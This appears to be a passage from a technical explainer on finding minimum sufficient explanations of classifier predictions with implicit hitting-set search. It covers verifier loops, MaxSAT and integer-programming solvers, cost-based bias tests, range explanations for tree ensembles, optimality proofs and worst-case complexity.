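The last two sets are subsets of the first two, so only {1, 2} and {1, 4} matter. Marques-Silva and colleagues pass them to a MaxSAT solver as the hard clauses "keep 1 or 2" and "keep 1 or 4", and the solver returns {1}. This step requires neither a verifier nor access to the model's internals.

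However, the guarantee covers only the sample. The other nine possible inputs include (1, 0, 1, 1), which has prediction 0 and differs from the original only on feature 2, so {1} no longer guarantees the prediction. With all nine added to the table, the smallest explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based explanations "optimistic" for this reason.

Explanations that are valid for a sample can also contradict each other. *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* (Mencía, Béjar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three yes/no features and a sample of six of the eight possible inputs. In that sample, "the first feature is 0" is a valid explanation for prediction 0, and "the second is 1 and the third is 0" is a valid explanation for prediction 1. The input (0, 1, 0), which is missing from the sample, fits both explanations, even though they are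 for different predictions.

Mencía and colleagues prove that a sample-based explanation is certain to remain valid for every larger sample only if the sample contains every input the explanation covers. This condition is demanding because, with 30 yes/no features, an explanation that keeps five of them covers more than 33 million inputs.

The disagreement sets do not have this weakness, because a sampled input with a different prediction is a real counterexample. Its disagreement set is therefore a valid constraint for the model itself. A hitting-set search could load these sets before its first call to the verifier, as long as the sampled inputs lie in the perturbation set.

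In the sample setting, solving the NP-hard problem can take less time than preparing its input. Marques-Silva and colleagues timed their algorithms on 30 data sets with 1,000 to over a million rows and 10 to 250 features. Once they had the minimal disagreement sets, finding a smallest explanation took at most 66.8 seconds, about the same as the 71.3 seconds for a subset-minimal one. Reducing the full list to its minimal sets was slower. This task takes only polynomial time, but it compares every set with every other, so the time grows quadratically and the list can come from a million rows, while the NP-hard problem has at most a few hundred variables. The reduction took more than 250 seconds on seven data sets and over eight hours on the worst.

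Where even this is too slow, a heuristic may be good enough. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) picks features by how many of the remaining disagreement sets they hit, with some weight on how often similar inputs share the feature's value. Its explanations took less than a second and averaged 2.48 features, against an optimum of 2.36, so an exact solver would save about one feature in every eight explanations on similar tables.

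### What costs can express

When used with a verifier, the hitting-set solver can also encode the user's preferences among explanations. For sentiment classifiers, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) let the user assign any positive cost to each word.

One of their examples shows why a reader may not want equal costs. The text is "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre". The network takes exactly ten words, so four filler symbols make up the length. When every vector may move by 0.05, there are five minimum explanations, each with six features. All five keep "strange" and "twisted". One also keeps "funny", "brilliant" and two fillers, while the other four each keep one other word and three fillers.

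Suppose a filler symbol costs 1.5 and a word still costs 1. The explanation with four words then costs 7, and the other four explanations cost 7.5 each. The text has only six words, so any explanation with seven or more features must include a filler and costs at least 7.5. The explanation with four words is therefore the only minimum. Costs can't remove the fillers entirely, because the six words alone are not sufficient. The network's prediction depends partly on the padding, which is useful to know when debugging the network.

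### Forcing words in: the smallest repair

A user can also force a feature into the explanation by fixing pᵢ = 1. The search then returns the minimum-cost sufficient explanation that contains that feature. Such an explanation always exists because keeping every feature is still allowed.

La Malfa and colleagues use this to repair explanations from heuristic tools. If such a tool returns a set that is not sufficient, they require the explanation to include the whole set and search for the fewest additional words that make it sufficient. In the four-feature model, suppose the tool returned {a, d}. This set misses only one minimal disagreement set, {b, c}, so the smallest repair adds either b or c. The result has three features, including d, which is no longer needed, while the minimum explanation has two. A repair keeps what the user has already seen, but it may be larger than an explanation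 found from scratch.

Their Anchors results, broken down by network and data set, show how often repair was necessary. They used fully connected and convolutional networks with at most 20,000 parameters, trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on tweets. The perturbation set was their nearest-neighbour box.

| Network and data | Neighbours that set the box | Average precision of Anchors | Sufficient explanations |
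| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, SST | 15 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 15 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 25 | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 25 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues note that these boxes are small compared with the range of replacement texts Anchors samples from, so one would expect such high-precision explanations to hold up better. The convolutional networks were tested with larger boxes, so their lower figures do not show that they are more fragile than the fully connected ones.

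### Forcing words out: a test for bias

Setting pᵢ = 0 keeps a feature out of the explanation, which may leave no solution. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words can change the prediction, where protected words are those that should not affect it, such as a director's name in a film review. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient explanation includes at least one protected word, so if there is no solution with all the protected words excluded, the decision is biased.

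If some sufficient explanation contains no protected words, then the set of all unprotected words is also sufficient, because it contains that explanation. Changing only protected words therefore can't alter the prediction. If changing only protected words does alter the prediction, the changed words form a disagreement set of only protected words, and every sufficient explanation must keep at least one of them.

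Such a disagreement set makes the integer program infeasible. For example, suppose a is protected in the version of the four-feature model with threshold 6, where dropping a alone flips the prediction. The disagreement set {a} requires a ≥ 1 and the exclusion requires a = 0, so the solver reports that the program has no solution. With threshold 5, excluding a only makes the explanation longer, because {b, c, d} is sufficient.

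La Malfa and colleagues implement the exclusion through costs. They give each protected word a higher cost than all the unprotected words combined, so the search includes one only if every explanation contains a protected word. If the lowest-cost explanation still contains one, the decision is biased, and the user can see which words the explanation needs. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", they excluded the name and let vectors move by up to 0.05. The search returned seven of the ten words, including "Derrida". Some vector within 0.05 of the name's own therefore changes the predicted sentiment while the other nine words stay the same, though that vector need not belong to another name.

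The proof also shows that a single verifier call, with every unprotected word held fixed, is enough for a yes or no answer. The full search is more useful when the decision passes, because it then produces the shortest explanation that does not mention the protected words. Passing does not rule out indirect discrimination, since a bank's model can ignore an applicant's ethnicity and still rely on a postcode that largely reveals it.

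The program accepts other linear conditions in the same way. For instance, a hospital could ask for an explanation that includes at most two laboratory tests, and the search would return the lowest-cost one or show that none exists.

### From "keep or free" to a range of values

An explanation that keeps numeric features at exact values, such as a height of 1.82 metres and a weight of 90 kilograms, guarantees nothing for someone who is 1.81 metres tall. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) therefore widens each value into a range that cannot grow further without losing the guarantee.

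The result can depend heavily on which range one widens first. Suppose a model approves a loan when income plus savings is at least 100, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the applicant has 90 for each. Widening income first gives "income from 10 up, savings from 90 up", which covers 9% of the possible combinations. Neither range can then grow without including applicants the model would reject. Yet "income from 50 up, savings from 50 up" also guarantees approval, and it covers 25%.

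*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) uses hitting-set search to find the ranges with the largest coverage for tree ensembles, in which many decision trees vote on the label. Each tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so a prediction can't change while every feature stays between the same two neighbouring thresholds. This leaves a finite number of ranges to choose from.

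The paper's small example is a random forest of three trees that classifies iris flowers. The flower to explain has a petal width of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 3. The forest compares petal width with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, so a range containing 0.2 starts at 0 and ends at 0.75, 1.55, 1.65 or 3. These ranges cover 25%, 52%, 55% and 100% of the scale, and the last one leaves the feature free.

The coverage of an explanation is the product of these shares over all features. Solvers for integer programs and MaxSAT need a sum, so Izza and colleagues maximise the sum of the logarithms instead, which has the same optimum. This is equivalent to minimising a total cost, where the cost of each range is minus the logarithm of its share. A free feature has cost 0, and narrower ranges have higher costs.

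The search begins with every range at its widest. Suppose the verifier returns a flower that differs from the original only in its petal width, 0.8, and that the forest labels this flower Versicolor instead of Setosa. The next candidate must exclude this flower, and only petal width can do that, so the solver adds a constraint that ends the petal-width range at 0.75. The new candidate is "petal width below 0.75" with every other feature free. Two of the three trees vote Setosa whenever petal width is below 0.75, so this candidate passes, and it covers a quarter of the input space.

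The forest compares petal length with 4.75, and the original flower's petal length is 1.4. If the counterexample had also had a petal length of 5.0, the constraint would have required the next candidate to end the range for petal width at 0.75 or the range for petal length at 4.75. A region of inputs leaves out a counterexample exactly when at least one of its ranges does. This is a finer form of the old rule of keeping at least one feature from each disagreement set.

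Izza and colleagues compare two ways to write this down. The first gives every possible range its own yes/no variable. A feature with 20 thresholds and a value in the middle needs 121 variables, and ruling out one counterexample can require switching off many of them. The second adds variables for where the range starts and ends, so the constraint in the example becomes one statement, "the range ends at or before 0.75".

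The explanation with the largest coverage may not be the one with the fewest features. An explanation that restricts two features to half their scales covers 25% of the space, while one that restricts a single feature to a tenth of its scale covers only 10%. Coverage also counts every combination of values equally, including combinations that never occur. Izza and colleagues offer a variant that measures each range by its share of the training data, but it still multiplies the shares as if the features were independent, which petal length and petal width are not.

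### Gurobi against RC2

For random forests, Izza and colleagues ran the search on 12 purely numerical data sets, with 25 random inputs from each and a limit of 900 seconds per input. They compared two solvers for the hitting-set problem, Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, and RC2, a MaxSAT solver. RC2 checked the candidates in both cases, so only the step that chose them differed.

The table shows five of the data sets. The RC2 column uses the better of the two encodings, and the last two columns compare one-at-a-time widening with the optimum.

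| Data set | Average solver calls | Gurobi, average seconds | RC2 timeouts out of 25 | Coverage, widened one at a time | Coverage, optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0 | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| Thyroid (ann-thyroid) | 7.3 | 2.19 | 0 | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Ecoli | 19.7 | 54.23 | 2 | 3.2% | 7.2% |
| Appendicitis | 62.7 | 97.23 | 11 | 5.3% | 18.4% |
| Wine | 140.7 | 196.06 | 20 | 1.5% | 3.5% |

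Gurobi finished all 300 inputs. RC2 timed out on 34 of them with the better encoding and on 68 with the simpler one. RC2 was slightly faster on three of the easy data sets, where both solvers needed less than a second.

On half of the data sets, the optimal ranges covered at least twice as much on average as the ranges widened one at a time. The largest difference was for an input from the ecoli data, where they covered about 6,350 times as much. The wine explanations also became much shorter, using 4.3 of the 13 features on average instead of 11.2. However, widening the ranges one at a time took less than a second on every data set. On the car data it also covered nearly as much, so the optimal ranges are hardly worth computing there for their coverage.

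Izza and colleagues caution that the gap between the solvers may have several causes. Their explanation is that hitting-set problems suit integer programming, because its solvers can combine the linear relaxation with branch and bound and with cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions. RC2 instead starts by trying to satisfy every soft clause, looks for groups of them that conflict with the hard clauses, and gives up as little weight as possible each time. Izza and colleagues consider this a good fit for purely logical problems, such as checking a candidate against a forest.

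The logarithms probably hurt RC2's performance because they give almost every range a different weight, and solvers of this kind tend to do better when many weights are equal. If so, the gap should be smaller for the ordinary problem of keeping as few features as possible, where every weight is 1. The study did not test that case.

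## The full search loop and why it ends at an optimum

The search runs the hitting-set solver and the verifier in turn. The 2018 version by Ignatiev and colleagues gives every feature the same cost, but the steps are the same for any positive costs:

1. Start with an empty list of disagreement sets.
2. Compute a minimum hitting set of the list. This is the candidate.
3. Run the verifier to check whether the candidate is sufficient.
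4. If it is, return the candidate and stop.
5. If it is not, add the counterexample's disagreement set to the list and go back to step 2.

### Four checks on the four-feature model

The four-feature model predicts "yes" when 3a + 2b + 2c + d is at least 5. All four features are 1 in the input, and here they all cost the same. One possible run looks like this:

| Check | Candidate | Features the counterexample sets to 0 | Score | Set added to the list |
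| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {} | a, b | 3 | {a, b} |
| 2 | {a} | b, c | 4 | {b, c} |
| 3 | {b} | a, d | 4 | {a, d} |
| 4 | {a, b} | no counterexample exists | at least 5 | none |

The first candidate is empty because the list is empty. After the first check, a and b would each hit the only set on the list, and the solver happens to pick a. After the second check, b is the only feature that hits both sets. After the third, no single feature hits all three sets, because {b, c} and {a, d} share no features. The solver then proposes a two-feature candidate, {a, b}, which passes the check.

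The run needed only three of the model's nine disagreement sets. It also involved some luck, because {a, c} and {b, d} hit the same three sets with two features. {a, c} would have passed too, but {b, d} would have failed, since setting a and c to 0 gives a score of 3. That failure would have added {a, c} to the list, and the fifth check would then have passed.

### Features can leave the candidate

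After a failed check, the next candidate can drop features as well as add them, so it isn't always larger. When {a} failed, the next candidate was {b}, because b alone hits both sets on the list.

As the list grows, the candidate never gets smaller. Any set that hits everything on the longer list also hits everything on the shorter one, so if it were smaller than the old candidate, the solver would have chosen it earlier.

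A feature is permanently required only if it forms a disagreement set on the list by itself, as feature a does when the threshold is 6. Otherwise, the other features together hit every set on the list, so the solver does not yet have to keep that feature.

*Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* contrasts this loop with online algorithms, which must choose an element from each missed set as it arrives and can never drop that element. Suppose such an algorithm picks b from {a, b}, then d from {a, d}, then c from {a, c}. It ends with {b, c, d}, which is sufficient but has one more feature than necessary. Its advantage is that it never has to solve a hitting-set problem.

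The search can also replace every feature in a candidate in a single step. Bacchus's *MaxSAT Current Solution Techniques* gives an example that adapts easily to a loan model. Suppose the model approves anyone who either owns a house or has a job, savings and a clean credit record. The applicant has all four. Including the house adds 5 to the explanation's total weight, and including any other feature adds 2.

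A refusal requires removing the house and at least one other feature. If each counterexample removes exactly one other feature, the first three candidates can be {}, {job} and {job, savings}, with total weights of 0, 2 and 4. Adding the credit record would bring the weight to 6, so the solver instead proposes {house}, which has a weight of 5 and passes the check.

### The same model when one feature is expensive

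If a costs 5 in the four-feature model and the others still cost 1, the search takes a different path:

| Check | Candidate | Cost | Set added to the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {} | 0 | {a, b} |
| 2 | {b} | 1 | {a, d} |
| 3 | {b, d} | 2 | {a, c} |
| 4 | {b, c, d} | 3 | none |

All three sets on the final list contain a, so keeping a alone would hit them all. That costs 5, while {b, c, d} costs 3. The equal-cost run showed that {a} is not sufficient, but this run ends without having to test it.

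If a has weight 2.5, the first three checks are the same, but {a} weighs less than {b, c, d} and becomes the fourth candidate. It fails, and the verifier returns a counterexample with disagreement set {b, c}. The lightest set that contains a and hits every set on the list now weighs 3.5, so the solver chooses {b, c, d}, which passes. In this run, b and d leave the candidate and then return.

### Why the first candidate to pass is a minimum

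Let C be the current candidate and E any sufficient explanation. Every sufficient explanation hits every disagreement set, so E hits all the sets on the list. Since C is the smallest set that hits them all, it is no larger than E.

This is true in every round and for every E. If C passes the check, it is a sufficient explanation and no other sufficient explanation is smaller, so C is a minimum explanation.

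Saikko, Wallner and Järvisalo (2016), in *Implicit Hitting Set Algorithms for Reasoning Beyond NP*, prove this for a general class of problems. They note that the cost need not be a sum over features, as long as adding anything to a set increases its cost. For example, a hospital might count the cost of drawing blood once and add a small amount for each test on the sample. The proof still holds because it only compares total costs, although the integer program would need an extra variable to record whether blood is drawn.

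The proof by Saikko and colleagues also covers tests that are not monotonic, such as replacing the left-out features with a baseline. A disagreement set is not a safe constraint for such a test, because a valid set may contain none of its features. They show that the search can instead record all the features outside the failed candidate as the constraint.

Every valid answer must hit every set on the list. The candidate is a minimum hitting set, so no valid answer can be smaller than it. The candidate failed its check, and its proper subsets are all smaller, so none of them is valid either. Every valid answer must therefore include something from outside the candidate. The search remains exact, but each failure rules out only the candidate and its subsets, so the search may need many more checks.

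### Why the search must stop

Every set already on the list shares at least one feature with the current candidate. A new disagreement set shares none, so it can't already be on the list. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of n features, so at most that many candidates can fail, and the search ends after at most 2ⁿ checks if every call to the verifier and the hitting-set solver finishes.

The argument works even when features can take infinitely many values, because the list records which features changed, not their new values. Ignatiev and colleagues give a small model that takes two integers and outputs 2 if neither is positive and 1 otherwise, so the input (3, 2) gives 1. The empty candidate has infinitely many counterexamples, such as (0, 0) and (−7, −100), but they all change both features and so give the same disagreement set. The solver then keeps one of the two features, and since both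 are positive in the input, the second check passes whichever it keeps.

The four-feature model has nine disagreement sets, so the search needs at most ten checks, and an unlucky series of counterexamples can use all ten. For an image with 784 pixels, the bound of 2ⁿ has 237 digits, so it only shows that the search is finite.

A failed check usually rules out more than one set of features. Once {b, c} is on the list, the solver can no longer propose {}, {a}, {d} or {a, d}. In the equal-cost run, three failed checks ruled out eight of the 16 possible sets. All of the remaining eight except {b, d} were sufficient.

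Solvers for maximum satisfiability use the same kind of loop, and results with them are also fairly encouraging. Bacchus reports that they typically need a few thousand sets to reach the optimum, though some problems require far too many.

### If the hitting-set solver makes a mistake

The optimality proof assumes that the candidate is the smallest set that hits every set on the list. Most programs of this kind find the candidate with a commercial integer-programming solver, which uses floating-point arithmetic and therefore rounds numbers. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, point out that such solvers sometimes return wrong answers.

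If the solver in the equal-cost run wrongly reported {b, c, d} as a minimum hitting set, the verifier would accept it, and the search would wrongly return these three features as a smallest explanation. The explanation would still be sufficient, because the verifier checks sufficiency separately. A rounding error could also produce a candidate that misses a set already on the list. The verifier might then return the same counterexample again, and the termination proof would no longer apply.

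Solvers with exact arithmetic avoid these errors but are slower. Ihalainen and colleagues cite a slowdown of about eight times for one leading solver. They also built the first version of the loop that outputs a proof of its result that another program can check. This version handles optimisation problems over yes/no variables with linear constraints. A commercial floating-point solver was still the fastest in their tests.

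Part of the result is easy to check by hand or with a short script, by running the classifier on a counterexample and seeing that the prediction changes. In the equal-cost run, doing this for {b, c} and {a, d} is enough to confirm that every explanation needs at least two features. Only the claim that {a, b} is sufficient depends on the verifier.

### From genomes to model explanations

Reiter's work on diagnosis had already combined conflicts with hitting sets. The general method emerged around 2010 in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best choice among a huge but finite number of options. Karp (2010) described the weighted problem in a conference talk, *Implicit Hitting Set Problems, Multi-Genome Alignment and Colorful Connected Subgraphs*. He observed that solvers could find optimal hitting sets fairly efficiently in practice, even though the problem is hard in theory.

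*Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* presented a general framework for such problems the following year. One of its examples is finding the smallest set of vertices that hits every cycle in a graph. A graph can have exponentially many cycles, but a candidate set is easy to check by deleting its vertices and looking for a cycle in what remains.

Unlike the loop above, the general algorithm in that paper keeps a hitting set known to be valid and tries to shrink it by swapping elements. It solves the hitting-set problem exactly only when no swap helps. *The Implicit Hitting Set Approach to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* applied the idea to aligning several genomes.

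Around the same time, Davies and Bacchus developed MaxHS, a solver for maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). In MaxSAT, a core is a group of soft clauses that cannot all hold together with the hard clauses, so every solution must give up at least one clause from each core. MaxHS finds the set of clauses with the lowest total weight that hits all the cores found so far, drops those clauses, and uses a logic solver to test whether the rest can hold together. If they can, the solution is optimal. Otherwise, the logic solver returns a new core.

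MaxHS stops when the logic solver finds a solution, and otherwise gets its next set to hit from the proof that none exists. Explanation search does the reverse, stopping when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists and otherwise getting its next set from the counterexample.

The approach worked well on large problems. According to Bacchus, MaxHS solved a 2017 competition problem with more than six million variables and 13 million clauses in under 800 seconds.

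In 2016, two groups applied the loop to propositional abduction, which looks for the set of hypotheses with the lowest total weight that explains the observations. The hypotheses must imply the observations, given a background theory, and they must not contradict that theory. Saikko and colleagues checked the two conditions separately in each round. On problems with five observations, the better of their two versions solved 266 within half an hour each, compared with 176 for a leading logic-programming solver.

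Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, then moved the check for contradictions into the hitting-set solver, so the solver never proposes hypotheses that contradict the theory. On a family of problems designed to show the difference, this cut the number of rounds at size eight from 2,242 to 35, and the time from three minutes to a small fraction of a second. The gains were smaller on the general benchmark, where the best version solved 321 of 847 problems with equal weights, against 245 for the earlier method, and 398 of 795 with unequal weights, against 389.

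When the search is used to explain a classifier's prediction, the model is the background theory, the prediction is the observation, and each hypothesis states that a feature has a certain value. A feature that can be any real number would give infinitely many hypotheses, so in 2018 Ignatiev and colleagues allowed only the values in the input, which leaves one hypothesis per feature. Because the model accepts that input, no selection of its values can contradict the model, so each round can omit the check for contradictions and run only the sufficiency check.

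### A relative of abstraction refinement

Bacchus says the MaxHS loop can also be viewed as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed this method in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* to check hardware designs and programs with too many states to examine directly. It uses a simplified model that merges groups of states and allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more.

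One of their examples is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The simplified model merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The property to check is that the light always eventually turns red again. Because green leads to yellow, the simplified model allows "go" to follow "go" forever, and the check produces a counterexample. The real light can't do this, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then splits the merged state and checks again. If the simplified model satisfies the property, so does the real system.

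Explanation search has the same structure. The list of disagreement sets is a simplified description of the explanations. It admits every sufficient explanation, but also some sets that are not sufficient. The solver uses only this description, and the verifier checks the solver's answer against the real model. If the answer fails, the search adds just enough detail to the description to exclude it. A conclusion drawn from the simplified description can also hold for the real problem. For example, if no single feature hits every set on the list, then no single feature is a sufficient explanation.

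The word "counterexample" can be confusing here because a counterexample in CEGAR may not be real. It comes from the simplified model, so the method has to check it. In explanation search, every counterexample is real, and the candidate explanation is uncertain. Explanation search also needs an exact optimiser because it looks for the smallest of many possible explanations, whereas CEGAR decides whether a property holds.

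The shared idea helps with both problems because handling "there is a set of features" and "for all values of the others" together is much harder for a solver than handling either separately. In 2016, Ignatiev and colleagues tried a version of MaxHS for abduction in which a single solver handled both parts in each check, and it solved none of their 1,642 benchmark problems.

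## Why the search can stall and what speeds it up

A failed check always rules out the candidate, but how many others it rules out depends on the size of the disagreement set. If that set contains m of the n features, it excludes every candidate made up only of the other n − m features, which is 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ candidates. Each extra feature in the disagreement set therefore halves the number excluded. In the four-feature model, {b, c} excludes four of the 16 possible candidates, {b, c, d} excludes two, and {a, b, c, d} excludes only the empty candidate.

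### Ten checks instead of four

The equal-cost run in the previous section took four checks. Suppose instead that the verifier sets every free feature to 0 whenever it finds a counterexample, and that whenever several hitting sets tie, the solver happens to pick one that fails:

| Check | Candidate | Score with all free features at 0 | Set added to the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {} | 0 | {a, b, c, d} |
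| 2 | {a} | 3 | {b, c, d} |
| 3 | {b} | 2 | {a, c, d} |
| 4 | {c} | 2 | {a, b, d} |
| 5 | {d} | 1 | {a, b, c} |
| 6 | {a, d} | 4 | {b, c} |
| 7 | {b, c} | 4 | {a, d} |
| 8 | {b, d} | 3 | {a, c} |
| 9 | {c, d} | 3 | {a, b} |
| 10 | {a, b} | 5 | none |

The search tries all nine of the model's insufficient sets because each failed check rules out only one new candidate. Each new disagreement set contains every feature outside the candidate, so it excludes only the candidate and its subsets, and the subsets were already excluded. With the best luck, three checks would have been enough. The empty candidate could fail and return the disagreement set {a, d}, then {a} could fail and return {b, c}, and then {a, b} would pass.

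Large counterexamples like these are plausible because the check does not favour ones that change few features, and the easiest way to flip a prediction is often to push every free feature in the direction that works against it.

### Ten features out of twenty

The search can be long even when the disagreement sets are small. Suppose a model has n yes/no features and predicts "yes" when at least k of them are 1, and all n are 1 in the input. Any k features then form a minimum explanation, because holding k features at 1 guarantees a "yes" and holding fewer does not.

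The prediction changes only when at most k − 1 features remain at 1, so every disagreement set has at least n − k + 1 features. A candidate with k − 1 features leaves exactly n − k + 1 free, and its only counterexample sets all of them to 0. The disagreement set therefore contains every feature outside the candidate and has the smallest size possible for this model.

A counterexample rules out a candidate of size k − 1 only if its disagreement set lies entirely within the n − k + 1 features the candidate leaves free. The disagreement set has at least n − k + 1 members, so it must contain all of those features. Each candidate of size k − 1 leaves a different set of features free, so each needs its own disagreement set.

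The solver does not propose k features while some set of k − 1 features still hits every set on the list. So before the search can end, the list must contain C(n, k − 1) sets, the number of ways to choose k − 1 features from n. For k = 3 and n = 4, that is six sets. For k = 10 and n = 20, it is 167,960, which takes nearly two days at one check per second. For k = 15 and n = 30, it is more than 145 million, which takes over four and a half years at the same rate.

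These figures are for the smallest possible disagreement sets. If every counterexample changes all the free features, the search with 20 features must also test every smaller candidate, and 431,910 checks fail.

The hitting-set problem is also hard to solve. With 10 out of 20, each constraint covers 11 features, so the linear relaxation can satisfy them all by setting every variable to 1/11. The total is then 20/11, or about 1.8, so even with the complete list of constraints, the relaxation proves only that an explanation needs at least two features. The solver has to raise that bound to 10 by branching or adding cuts.

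Bacchus gives the equivalent case for maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), with 2n clauses of equal weight, at most n − 1 of which can be satisfied at the same time. The solver then needs at least C(2n, n) sets, a result Bacchus credits to Davies's 2013 work.

Finding an explanation of the right size is easy here because any ten features are sufficient, and nearly all of the search time goes into proving that no set of nine is.

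### Why no method can always be fast

The k-of-n model is hard for this search but easy for other methods. For instance, deleting features one at a time finds a minimum explanation in 20 checks, though it does not prove that the explanation is minimum. But for neural networks in general, there is strong reason to believe no method is always fast.

NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, "is there a group of five radio masts that covers every town?" is in NP, because a computer can quickly check whether a given group covers every town. The class Σ₂ᵖ ("Sigma-2-P"), one level higher, contains questions of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some easily checked condition holds?" A chess puzzle has this form if it asks whether White has a move that leads to a winning position after every possible reply,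 provided that winning positions are easy to recognise.

An explanation of at most B features exists if there is a set of that size or smaller that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same under every allowed change to the other features. Even if the right set is given, confirming it takes a verifier call, which must solve an NP-hard problem.

A problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard if one can quickly translate every problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ into it. Refaeli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that finding minimum explanations is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general neural networks. They prove the same for a much narrower family of networks, which add up the outputs of small parts that each take in at most a fixed number of features. The difficulty disappears if each part takes in only one feature, a case covered in a later section.

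Suppose a method could always find a minimum explanation with the number of verifier calls, and the work between calls, both polynomial in the size of the problem. It could then solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ with polynomially many calls to an NP solver. This would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and adds another "there is" or "for every" at each level, so that all the higher levels would be no harder than the second. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, although nobody has proved it.

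If the hierarchy does not collapse, the number of calls must grow faster than any polynomial on some inputs. Refaeli and colleagues conclude that the worst case takes exponentially many calls, but that requires a stronger assumption, because a quantity such as n^(log n) outgrows every polynomial and is still far below 2ⁿ. For hitting-set search in particular, the exponential bound needs no assumption, because the k-of-n model forces an exponential number of rounds.

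The work between calls must be limited because a method with unlimited time could check every input itself and never call the verifier. The result still applies to hitting-set search. If the search's list stayed polynomially long, polynomially many calls to an NP solver would be enough to find each minimum hitting set, and the existence of such a search would contradict the same assumption.

All of this concerns the worst case. It does not show how often the search is hard for a trained network and a real input. The remedies below are aimed at the many cases between the easiest and the worst.

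### Shrinking a counterexample

The most direct remedy is to shrink each disagreement set before adding it to the list. Suppose the candidate {a} in the four-feature model fails with {b, c, d}. The search can put d back to 1 and run the model again. The score is 4, still a "no", so d leaves the set. Also putting back either b or c raises the score to 6 and restores the "yes", so both must stay in the set. The reduced set {b, c} excludes twice as many candidates as {b, c, d}.

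With yes/no features, restoring each feature in turn to see whether the disagreement set needs it takes one run of the model per feature, which is much less computation than a verifier call. With continuous features, this test can keep features that the set doesn't need. Suppose a bank approves a loan when income plus savings is at least 120, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the applicant has 100 for each. The verifier returns a refused applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 60. Restoring either value to 100 gets the loan approved, so both features seem necessary. But an applicant with an income of 0 and savings of 100 is also refused, so {income} is a disagreement set by itself.

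To find it, the search has to call the verifier with savings fixed and income free to take any value. A full reduction makes one call for each feature in the set, which could add hundreds of calls per round for an image with 784 pixels. These calls should usually be easier than the main check because they leave fewer features free. If one times out, the search can leave that feature in the set, since the original counterexample is still valid.

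The failed attempts are useful too. When the verifier proves that changing c alone cannot flip the prediction, it also proves that the other three features, {a, b, d}, are a sufficient explanation. The search can store this set as the best explanation so far.

*Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving* (2025) describes the same effect for weighted constraint satisfaction problems, in which the penalty depends on the values chosen for the variables. Its search collects cost vectors instead of feature sets, and it strengthens each vector as far as possible before adding it. The algorithm would be correct without this step, but the paper calls the step "fundamental" because it makes the lower bound on the optimal cost grow faster. Each attempt to strengthen a vector takes another solver call.

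How much strengthening is best is an open question. *Empirical Evaluation of the Implicit Hitting Set Approach for Weighted CSPs* (2025) considers four options: no strengthening, partial strengthening, strengthening until the cost reaches that of the best solution found so far, and strengthening as far as possible. The third option is attractive because it stops once it has done enough to exclude lower-cost solutions than the best one known.

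In their 2016 work on propositional abduction, Ignatiev and colleagues reduced each set only partially. Their solver tried to remove only a fifth of the set's members, starting with those of lowest weight. This order makes sense because adding a set raises the minimum total weight of a hitting set by at most the weight of the added set's lightest member. Once the light members are gone, the hitting-set solver has to choose a heavier one.

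### Recording only the features that changed

The search can also get smaller sets without extra checks by recording only the features that the counterexample changed. Recording every feature outside the candidate is the simplest alternative and is also valid, but it produces the ten-check run above on any model with the same sufficient sets.

Suppose a model has 20 yes/no features but uses only the first, and all features are 1 in the input. If the search records every feature outside each failed candidate, it may fail 20 times, on the empty set and each of the 19 irrelevant features, before it tries the first feature. If the verifier instead gives each irrelevant free feature a random value and the search records only the features whose values changed, each failure eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant features. The search then fails about four times on average, even if the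 solver always picks an irrelevant feature when it can.

Ignatiev and colleagues built this rule into the 2018 algorithm for machine-learning models. The rule came from their abduction work, where they also reported an exponential reduction in the number of rounds. The experiments suggest that something other than the rule caused that reduction.

The solvers in the 2016 comparison all recorded only the falsified hypotheses when a selection failed to imply the observations. They differed in how they handled selections that contradicted the background theory. The experiment used problems without a solution, in which many selections were contradictory:

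| How the solver handles a contradictory selection | Rounds at size 4 | Rounds at size 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record every hypothesis outside it | 2,401 | not finished in 30 minutes |
| Require dropping at least one of its hypotheses | 51 | 2,242 |
| Never propose one | 19 | 35 |

The second solver spent exactly 2ⁿ of its rounds on contradictions at size n, which is 256 at size 8. The third had no such rounds because its hitting-set solver also contained the background theory. On another family of problems, Ignatiev and colleagues added the observations to the hitting-set solver as well, and the number of rounds at size 8 fell from 1,995 to 27.

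This saving does not carry over to explanations of a classifier's prediction, because no candidate there can contradict the model. But the first row shows how little it narrows the search to record everything outside a failed candidate.

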